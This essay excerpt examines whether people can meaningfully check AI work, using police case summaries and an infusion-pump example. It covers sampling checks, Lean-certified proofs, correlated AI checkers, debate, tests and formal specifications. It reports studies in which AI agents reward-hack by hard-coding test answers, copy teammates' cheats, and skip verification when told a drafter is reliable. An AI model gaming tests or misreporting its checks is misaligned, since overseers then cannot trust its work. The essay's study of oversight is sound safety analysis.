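Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that requiring a person to check general-purpose AI is often "conceptually incoherent". They accept that people can oversee a narrow tool, such as one that estimates how likely two photographs are to show the same face. The tool gives a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds context it lacks.

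A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does analysis that a police officer would otherwise do. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. An officer who already knows it doesn't need the summary, and one who works it out has done the work the AI was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police can have the time saving or meaningful oversight, but not both in full.

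They did not measure how long officers take to check summaries, so the strength of the argument depends on how closely checking resembles doing the work. An organisation saves time if:

time to instruct the AI + time to check and correct < time to do the work without AI

Checking can take much less effort than doing the work when each claim comes with its source. If a summary states that a witness saw a red van at 9.40 and gives the page of the witness statement, an officer can confirm that in seconds. Omissions are harder to catch, because if the summary leaves out a second witness who saw the van an hour later, the officer may have to read the whole file to notice. Relins and Birks are therefore right about any summary whose reader needs to be sure that nothing important is missing.

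Officers could check only some of the claims, but this gives much less assurance in a long document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how often a document with two false claims passes if a reviewer checks five claims at random. For a document of *n* claims, the chance that both false ones escape is:

(*n* − 5)/*n* × (*n* − 6)/(*n* − 1)

The document passes 22% of the time with ten claims and 88% of the time with 80. Simulations using claims from two fact-checking datasets gave almost the same figures.

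Suppose that half of all documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. Bańka and Chudziak found that a reviewer must check seven claims in a ten-claim document, or 53 in an 80-claim document, to be 90% sure that a document which passes is sound. Checking two-thirds of a document saves only a little time. The model assumes that the reviewer recognises every false claim and that all claims matter equally. An officer who knows which facts a charge depends on could do better than one who picks claims at random.

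The strongest counterexamples are proposals that come with a *certificate*, evidence that makes the work quick to check even if the work was long. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages.

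The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the short statement of the hypothesis, and programs checked the rest. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking every step of a proposal therefore doesn't always require repeating the work, or even understanding it.

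Police summaries have no equivalent, because nobody can state in advance exactly what a good one must contain. Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for AI systems that gives an upper limit on how often small random changes to the input lead to a wrong answer. It suits a network with a fixed set of answers, such as one that decides whether a car should brake. It would not help with a summary, which can have many acceptable versions.

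People can also save time while still insisting on understanding the result. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI. The overall gain is smaller than the speedup on some tasks, which AI can do in minutes instead of hours, partly because AI is still poor at some steps. This is one person's impression, but Relins and Birks would predict almost no gain.

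Even if checking an output took no time or effort, people would still have some work to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that someone who can tell whether an output is correct may still not know what the correct output is. The pump manufacturer would still have to find out how nurses type before it could write the requirement.

### Asking for something easier to check

A manufacturer that cannot follow a proposal can ask for a simpler one. Instead of the typing network, the agent could propose that the pump ignore a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds. An engineer can understand this rule in a minute and test every gap from one to 1,000 milliseconds in an afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs that differ as little as possible from ones people already trust. Simpler designs lose some functions, however. For example, a fixed delay can't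 adapt to a keypad that bounces for longer as it wears out, which the network might have learned to do.

The manufacturer can also require the agent to set out its claims, evidence and assumptions so reviewers can find them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument only once, whereas every reader of a badly structured one has to reconstruct it. If five reviewers each need two hours to work out what a safety analysis assumes, a list of assumptions could save up to ten hours. Reviewers would still have to look for assumptions the agent left out.

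If a complex function is necessary, engineers can divide the product so that a small, simple part handles the greatest danger. Littlewood and Strigini suggest keeping safety monitors as independent of the main control system as possible. For the pump, a separate chip could stop delivery whenever the rate exceeds a fixed maximum for the drug. Engineers could check that chip thoroughly without understanding the network. But it would not protect a patient who receives 10 millilitres an hour instead of 100, because both rates are below the maximum.

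Dividing a proposal into parts for different reviewers has a similar weakness. Each part may meet its own specification while the combination fails, as happened with the half-second rule and the arrow key that lowers the rate. Somebody still has to understand how the parts interact. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of non-experts could judge new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, however finely the task was divided.

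### Limiting what depends on it

An organisation can use a proposal it only partly understands if less depends on the result. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers must state exactly what they are claiming. The manufacturer could let the typing network display "Did you mean 100?" but not change any digits. Nurses would then see more prompts and might start to dismiss them without reading them.

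British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. To make a plant safer than that, its designers had to add separate protection, which costs money and needs its own vetting.

Restrictions can also weaken over time. Relins and Birks describe an incident summary that seems to be a minor administrative aid until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. An organisation that approves an AI tool only for low-stakes work therefore has to keep track of how people use the tool's outputs.

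### Gathering evidence in stages, or refusing

The manufacturer could release the typing network to a few hospitals and expand its use as evidence accumulates. If 1,000 pumps run continuously for a year without a dangerous failure, they provide about 8.8 million hours of experience, which by the rule of three supports a rate below about one dangerous failure in 2.9 million hours. This may be enough for some uses, but it is about 340 times weaker than aviation's target. The first patients also bear more of the risk.

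The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. If the manufacturer updates the network every month, each version accumulates only about 730,000 hours, enough to support a rate of one failure in roughly 240,000 hours. A network that kept learning from each nurse would change constantly, so no version would build up much of a record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, so engineers can't assume that a revised version is at least as safe as the old one.

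A 2011 paper describes three options for a system whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance. An organisation can deploy it with limited confidence, set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, or not deploy it. The paper treats choosing a lower requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle. At the pump manufacturer, engineers could estimate the risk, but hospitals and patients could reasonably claim a say in whether to accept it.

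Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks and have used them to show how it behaves. Where a narrow tool could do the job, they want forces to use that instead. They worry that once a force depends on a system, the money it has spent and the habits of its staff will make it hard to stop using the system.

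Refusing an output can also leave people worse off, depending on what they will use instead. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes too, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the overall risk even if nobody could show that it almost never fails. If the pump manufacturer rejects the typing network and does nothing else, nurses keep a keypad that can turn 10 into 100. Rejecting the network is much easier to justify when the manufacturer can use the 50-millisecond rule instead.

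## Can other AI systems do the checking?

An *AI checker* is an AI system that people use to find errors in another AI system's proposals. It could read the pump manufacturer's changes about as fast as the agents write them. Companies such as Meta already use AI reviewers on ordinary code. The amount of work left for people depends on how the checking is arranged.

| Arrangement | What a person still has to judge |
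|---|---|
| One AI lists suspected faults | Whether each fault is real, and what the list leaves out |
| Several AIs check, and someone pools their findings | The same, with a longer list |
| Two AIs argue for opposite answers | Which argument is right |
| An AI approves proposals alone | Which proposals it may approve, and how often it is wrong |

### A list of suspected faults

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak had to make the errors harder to find after the models easily found the first set, so the scores depend heavily on which errors Litvak chose.

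GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. A person who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour and a half to check one paper's comments. Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of the other comments identified real flaws in the original papers.

A second benchmark does measure them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested twelve systems. These included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the team's own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks calculations.

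| System | Instructions | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

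Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3%. Readers therefore learn little from the statement "We had an AI check it" unless the organisation also reports which system it used and how it set the system up.

Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the astrophysics papers when given the detailed instructions, but none when given the single-sentence instruction, although it had the same tools. Even with the detailed instructions, it did not open the cited papers. Skepthical is required to open them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. The manufacturer should build important checks into the process instead of leaving them to the agent.

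Zubeldia and colleagues also graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. Across the ten systems that caught a meaningful number of errors in astrophysics, the detection rate for numerical errors rose from 54% for subtle ones to 72% for blatant ones. For citation errors it rose from 9% to only 24%, even though a blatant citation error could reverse the cited paper's conclusion. The grades reflect how noticeable an error is, which may have little to do with how harmful it is. The agent's half-second rule would probably count as subtle, since the code does exactly what its author intended.

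For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on copies with no planted errors were clearly wrong. Flags about mathematics were wrong much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models made nearly all of these judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

These scores are not directly comparable with the roughly 30% that the BMJ's reviewers managed, because the papers and errors were different and neither AI benchmark had people review the same material.

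A better display of the AI's work does not necessarily help people judge it more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A list of faults may also draw attention away from everything else, as the AI marks did in the breast-screening study where readers overlooked unmarked cancers.

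### Pooling several checkers

Litvak pooled the systems' findings, which covered 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. AI checkers could miss the pump's lost zero in the same way if the specification leaves out fast double taps.

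Pooling also makes the list much longer. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 a paper. Many would be duplicates, but a person or a program would have to merge them.

In practice, two checkers' misses are usually neither unrelated nor identical. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is:

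m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is what both would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap, which equals the correlation multiplied by the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If each checker misses 20% and the correlation is 0.5:

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.27 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

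At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get past both checkers as the manufacturer would expect if it assumed the checkers were independent. The second checker still helps, because one alone would miss 20%.

In the astrophysics papers, the correlations between different reviewing systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code were among the less similar pairs, at 0.27. Their scores imply that together they would catch about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. If their misses were unrelated, they would catch 88%. Misses also overlapped in Litvak's results, where all eleven systems missed the same seven errors out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any given one would have been about 1 in 6,500.

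Shared errors do more damage when the checkers vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

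Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. The models' vote was barely more accurate than the best single model on one set of questions and 6.5 percentage points less accurate on another.

Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. The figure of two votes also may not apply to faults in pump software. But unanimous approval by several AI checkers is clearly weaker evidence than it looks. For a safety-critical change, it is better to collect every fault the checkers report than to count their votes, because then eight approvals cannot outvote the one checker that found the lost zero.

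### Why checkers miss the same errors

The most obvious reason checkers miss the same errors is that they share a model. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Checkers from different developers can also miss the same errors, because they learned from similar data or lack the same knowledge about how nurses work.

Giving the checkers different evidence seems to help. Skepthical and Claude Code worked from the same detailed instructions, but the citation and number errors they caught were almost unrelated, with correlations of about 0.04. Skepthical read the cited papers and was the best system on citations, while Claude Code ran its own scripts and was the best on numbers. For the pump, one checker could read the code and another could operate a simulated keypad without seeing the code or the agent's explanation.

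Shared context can undo this separation. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that its drafter had a lower error rate than it really did, a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer acknowledged that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection. The manufacturer should therefore keep the agent's track record and confident summary away from the checker, since a warning may not be enough.

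AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that simply returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating, and 7% of agents working alone did it anyway. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

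Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Honest warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

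These agents were writing code, and Vaid did not test whether checkers learn to tolerate the same shortcuts. That risk is plausible if a checker takes its standards from past approvals. Suppose one of the pump manufacturer's agents disables a keypad test that keeps failing, and the change is accepted. Later agents may copy it, and a checker that compares new changes with accepted ones would not flag them. A rule that only people may disable a safety test would prevent this, whatever the checker has learned.

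### Two AI systems that argue before a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for questions that the judge could not easily answer alone but might settle once one system points out a flaw in the other's case.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Later debates helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but they helped less consistently when the judge had all the information.

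The usual comparison is with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges can do badly in this setup. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one earlier experiment agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges made many errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agent that writes a persuasive summary of its own pump change is in much the same position as these advisers.

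*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements on a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose again after hearing from the AI. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

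Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so part of the rise from 41.3% could come from people guessing again. After the debate, they were still wrong 42% of the time. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and letting them discuss the question first didn't improve it further. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. None of these accuracy rates would be high enough for approving a pump update.

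Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Many debate experiments also prevent the judge from checking the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles behind them. An engineer at the pump manufacturer could check the evidence directly by examining a keypad.

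*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairings where the critic made no difference, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

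Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first message. The study tested only five pairings and used only AI judges, so the finding may not hold for people. It suggests a low-effort arrangement for the pump, in which a separate AI writes one criticism, such as "tap zero twice within half a second and the pump drops a digit", and an engineer tries it. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

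### An AI that approves alone

Meta's RADAR already approves some low-risk code changes without a person reading them. People then have to judge the checker instead of each change. They decide which kinds of change it may approve, measure how often it is wrong and limit the damage when it is. Programs that check mathematical proofs also accept proofs nobody has read, but they apply fixed rules and are not AI.

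Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of what the AI accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A type of result could move from human to AI review if the audits show that AI judges it at least as well as the experts do, and move back if later audits no longer show this. By the rule of three, the sample would have to be very large to bound the rate of rare, dangerous faults.

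Research done by AI agents shows AI review both failing and recovering. The agents wrote software to certify results for a set of 289 optimisation problems and reported success on 269. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the original results passed a recheck, and a new run certified 203. The agents found the mistake before any person had looked at the work, which favours AI review. But anyone who had acted on the first report would have relied on certificates that did not prove the results.

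Gusev and Bernal Neira add that agents found every error they know of in this body of work. This evidence is weakened by the fact that people had reviewed only part of the work, so it could easily still contain an error that all the agents missed.

### Must a person still endorse the result?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even if AI could verify its own work perfectly, a person in high-stakes fields must still understand the result, endorse it and accept responsibility for its use. In response to the complaint that human validation creates bottlenecks, they propose that organisations record each validation so that others can reuse it. For example, one senior engineer might validate a design rule that 99 other developers then rely on. Reusing validations would help with a rule for handling keypads, but less with a new change that might break the rule.

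Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that responsibility should stay with a person or an institution, but they reject the idea that a person must therefore review everything. They expect that requirement to produce review in name only. *READY or Not* (2026) raises a similar concern and cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. There were exceptions to that average, and the Swedish screening trial shows that a well-designed combination can beat human readers.

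Whether a weaker human check adds safety depends on what the person is allowed to do. Suppose ten of the manufacturer's 1,000 changes are dangerous and an AI checker stops nine, which is better than any system's overall score in the two benchmarks. An engineer then reviews everything and catches 30% of the dangerous changes the AI missed. Suppose also that if the engineer is allowed to release changes the AI rejected, a fifth of the nine dangerous ones are released.

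| Who decides | Dangerous changes that escape |
|---|---|
| The AI checker alone | 1 |
| The AI checker, and an engineer who can only reject more | 0.7 |
| The AI checker, and an engineer who can also overrule its rejections | 2.5 |

An engineer who can only reject changes makes the pump somewhat safer, but one who can freely release changes the AI has rejected makes it more dangerous than having no engineer at all. Somebody must still be able to overrule the AI, or its false alarms would block sound repairs. The manufacturer could require a test result or a second engineer's agreement before anyone releases a rejected change.

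At 48 minutes a change, the engineer also spends 800 hours a year on checks that stop an average of 0.3 dangerous changes a year, or about one every three years. That could be worthwhile if the change would have killed someone, but every urgent repair also has to wait for the engineer.

An extra AI check can be wasteful for the same reason. In one of Lijo's comparisons, a cheaper model drafted 20 briefs and a stronger one checked every figure. The stronger model found nothing to correct, and the process cost 2.2 times as much as having it write the briefs itself.

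The case for making a person responsible is stronger than the case for having that person reread every line. The head of software safety could still sign off on each release while AI checkers do most of the reading. Engineers would spend the time saved looking for problems the checkers are likely to miss, for example by watching nurses use the keypad and asking what the specification leaves out. They would also need to keep reviewing some code themselves, or they may lose the skill to tell when a checker is wrong.

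## Can tests and mathematical proof replace human reading?

Some programmers rely so heavily on automatic checks that they have stopped reading their agents' code. On 23 July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, announced a strategy to "not read any of the code", saying this was the only way to benefit from the agents' productivity. He surrounded the agents with tests and other constraints, and reported "very high confidence" in the results. Seemann reports in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) that Martin had backed away from this set-up by October, but does not say whether Martin went back to reading code.

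Seemann, also a programmer, at first wondered how anyone could know that unread code is correct, but then conceded that reading never caught every bug either. On this view, a process without human readers only has to let through fewer defects than one with them. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that, but does not claim that anyone has achieved it. The standard is reasonable for an online shop, which can refund a miscalculated discount, but too loose for an infusion pump, because a process could let through fewer bugs overall and still let through more of the kind that kill patients.

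### What tests can show

A passed test shows only that the code handled the input someone tried, so a lot depends on how thorough the tests are. Martin's constraints included two measures of thoroughness. *Coverage* is the share of the code that the tests run. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks that at least one test fails each time. Suppose the pump agent's half-second rule has two tests. One requires signals 10 milliseconds apart to count as one press, and the other requires signals a full second apart to count as two. The tests run every line, so coverage is 100%. If the tool deletes the rule, the first test fails. If the tool shortens the delay from 500 milliseconds to 50, both tests still pass, so an engineer learns that the tests do not establish how long the delay should be.

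Randomised testing, or *fuzzing*, tries inputs that nobody thought of. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both fuzzing and proof, found that fuzzing exposes real bugs in programs with millions of lines. A fuzzer would soon send the pump two zeros 200 milliseconds apart. But it needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, a difficulty researchers call the *oracle problem*. If the expected result comes from the agent's own rule, a single zero will look correct.

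Even carefully chosen tests miss many errors. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to resolve 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests for 425 of the reports (85%). AI auditors then wrote new tests, looking for any input on which Claude's fix failed and the project's accepted fix passed. They found such an input for 134 of the 425 passing fixes, which is nearly a third, though Ma and colleagues describe it as a quarter.

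Some of these differences may be harmless, since a vague bug report can allow two reasonable fixes. The auditors may also have missed some faults. Either way, a programmer who followed Martin's strategy with tests like these would have accepted many demonstrably wrong fixes.

### How a machine-checked proof works

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. For the pump's keypad, the process would have four steps:

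1. People write the specification in a formal language. Here it would be the earlier requirement that signals from one key count as one press if less than 30 milliseconds apart, and as two if more than 100.
2. The AI writes the code, along with a proof that the code meets the specification for every sequence of signals.
3. A *proof checker*, a program that applies fixed rules of logic, examines each step of the proof. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow.
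4. People confirm that the checker examined the right statement and that the proof has no gaps or unapproved assumptions. Lean, for example, has a command called "sorry" that lets an author skip a step.

Nobody has to trust the AI in step 3. Donaldson calls this combination of AI and independent checking "a marriage made in heaven". If the agent submitted its half-second rule, the proof would fail however persuasive the agent's summary was, because the rule counts two taps 150 milliseconds apart as one.

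However, people have to trust the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let it accept a false statement. Running a second checker written by other people reduces this risk. Lean lists a public benchmark of independent proof checkers that opened in 2026.

The proof also has to be about the code that will run. The tools Ma and colleagues used cannot verify ordinary Python projects directly, so they verified a version of each fix in another form and compared it with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. They also described existing functions with *axioms*, statements the proof assumes are true. Ma and colleagues therefore say that their guarantee is not a proof. A pump manufacturer would have to check that the verified version matches the real code and that the axioms are true. It would also have to trust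 the compiler that turns the code into instructions for the chip.

Engineers can sometimes avoid writing a proof by having a program search for counterexamples. The tool described in *ESBMC* examines every possible run of a program up to a fixed number of steps. It could find the lost zero within a few keystrokes, but a clean search of ten steps leaves the eleventh unchecked. A method called *k-induction* can close that gap by showing two things:

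- The requirement holds for the first *k* steps.
- Whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next one.

If both are true, the requirement holds however long the pump runs.

### What proof used to cost

Before AI, proof took too much labour for most software. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, verifying the system again took about a person-year. Automatic tools needed less labour, but Amazon found that small, seemingly unrelated edits could make a previously successful verification fail. These false alarms delay a release but don't let a fault through.

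AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to write. Donaldson had never used the proof assistant Lean before proving a sizeable result in it with AI, and now works on a project to build verified software for running language models. If an AI agent can repair a proof overnight, it is practical for a manufacturer to verify every revision of its pump's software.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to read the specification, which may be long. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 4,000 lines that define the programming languages involved. Users can ignore the definitions of languages used only inside the compiler, but someone still has to check a substantial document to be sure the proof means what they think it means.

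### A proved limit that still permits an overdose

Suppose a drug's maximum safe dose is 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the bag contains 1,600 micrograms per millilitre. For an adult who weighs 80 kilograms, the highest safe rate is:

60 minutes × 10 × 80 ÷ 1,600 = 30 millilitres an hour

Suppose a manufacturer specifies that an infusion pump must never exceed 30 millilitres an hour, and an AI agent proves that its code complies. A child who weighs 8 kilograms should receive at most 3 millilitres an hour, but the proved limit allows ten times that. The proof is still correct, because the specification doesn't limit the rate by weight.

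Adding more to the specification helps, but each version still permits some harm:

| What the specification requires | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|
| A rate of at most 30 millilitres an hour | Ten times the maximum dose for the child |
| A rate within the limit for the weight entered | 2.2 times the maximum if someone enters pounds as kilograms |
| The same, with the weight confirmed in kilograms | A pump that never delivers anything |

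A pump that always stays at zero, as in the last row, satisfies an upper limit. So the specification also has to require that the pump deliver the rate the nurse entered whenever that rate is safe.

Programmers can have a tool reject code that mixes pounds and kilograms. This would catch a mismatch between two parts of the software, like the mix-up of metric and American units that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. But it would not stop a nurse from typing a child's weight in pounds into a box meant for kilograms.

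### What a correct specification is worth

Ma and colleagues found that giving Claude a correct formal specification for each bug raised the share of fixes that passed the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. Telling Claude only which part of the program to change raised the share to 88.2%, so about three points of the gain came from that information.

When Claude had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, the share stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote passed an audit by other AI systems. Those that failed were usually right about the functions they described but left out others that the fix needed.

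A company should not expect the 95% figure to hold in practice. The AI system that wrote the correct specifications had seen the accepted fix and the hidden tests, although the researchers checked that the specifications did not reveal the fix. A manufacturer facing a new fault has no accepted fix to work from.

Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English. With these, Claude passed the tests on 97.8% of tasks, but only 80.0% held up when auditors searched for counterexamples. With formal specifications, nearly every fix that passed the tests also passed verification. The two groups faced different checks, so the comparison is not exact. Formal specifications still have a practical advantage, because a machine can check the code against them for all inputs.

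### When the specification misstates the intent

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files that AI systems wrote for 762 programming tasks. Each file contained code, a specification and a proof for the verification tool Verus. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed all three further checks, which tested whether the specification had any content, gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and was equivalent to a reference specification.

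In one task, the program had to return the shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still comply.

Some of the other 57.7% of specifications were correct. A tool may fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are, and the error can be in the reference. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, it matched 10 of the 11 AI-written files that had failed the comparison.

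An AI that sees the code can also copy the code's mistake into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models written requirements and 903 faulty programs, without revealing the faults. A faithful specification would have made verification fail, but some faulty programs passed because the specification was too weak or described what the program did instead of what it should do. The problem remained even when a model first worked out the requirements without seeing the code. For the pump, an AI could write that signals within 500 milliseconds count as one press, and then prove that the half-second rule does that.

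A specification can also be wrong because it excludes inputs that matter. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, built a specification that classified every sample output correctly but accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They wrote it as a demonstration, so it does not show how often AI makes this mistake. A pump specification might require every press to register once, but only if nurses wait more than half a second between taps. The agent's rule would meet that specification, but the proof would not cover a nurse who types 100 quickly.

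Engineers can test a specification before relying on it. Ma and colleagues required that the original faulty code, and versions containing small deliberate faults, fail verification. The pump manufacturer could run the same test on the old software that registers one keystroke as two, and on the half-second rule. If either passes verification, the specification is too weak. Nair and colleagues propose checking separately that the specification accepts all the required inputs, which nurses could help list. Such tests catch only the mistakes that someone thinks to try, so a person who knows how nurses use the pump should also read the specification.

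### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

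About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The error therefore did not get past a proof checker. A complete Lean proof would very probably have exposed it, because the checker would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error would probably have been in that group even if Lean code made no difference.

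Lean code also does not guarantee that a paper's main result is correct. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

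Someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim, but that can take far less reading than checking the proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another set of OpenAI proofs that came with twelve formal statements, which a person checking the translation could read instead of 249 pages. A pump's requirements are harder to state than a theorem because they depend on how nurses behave.

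### From a proof to certified software

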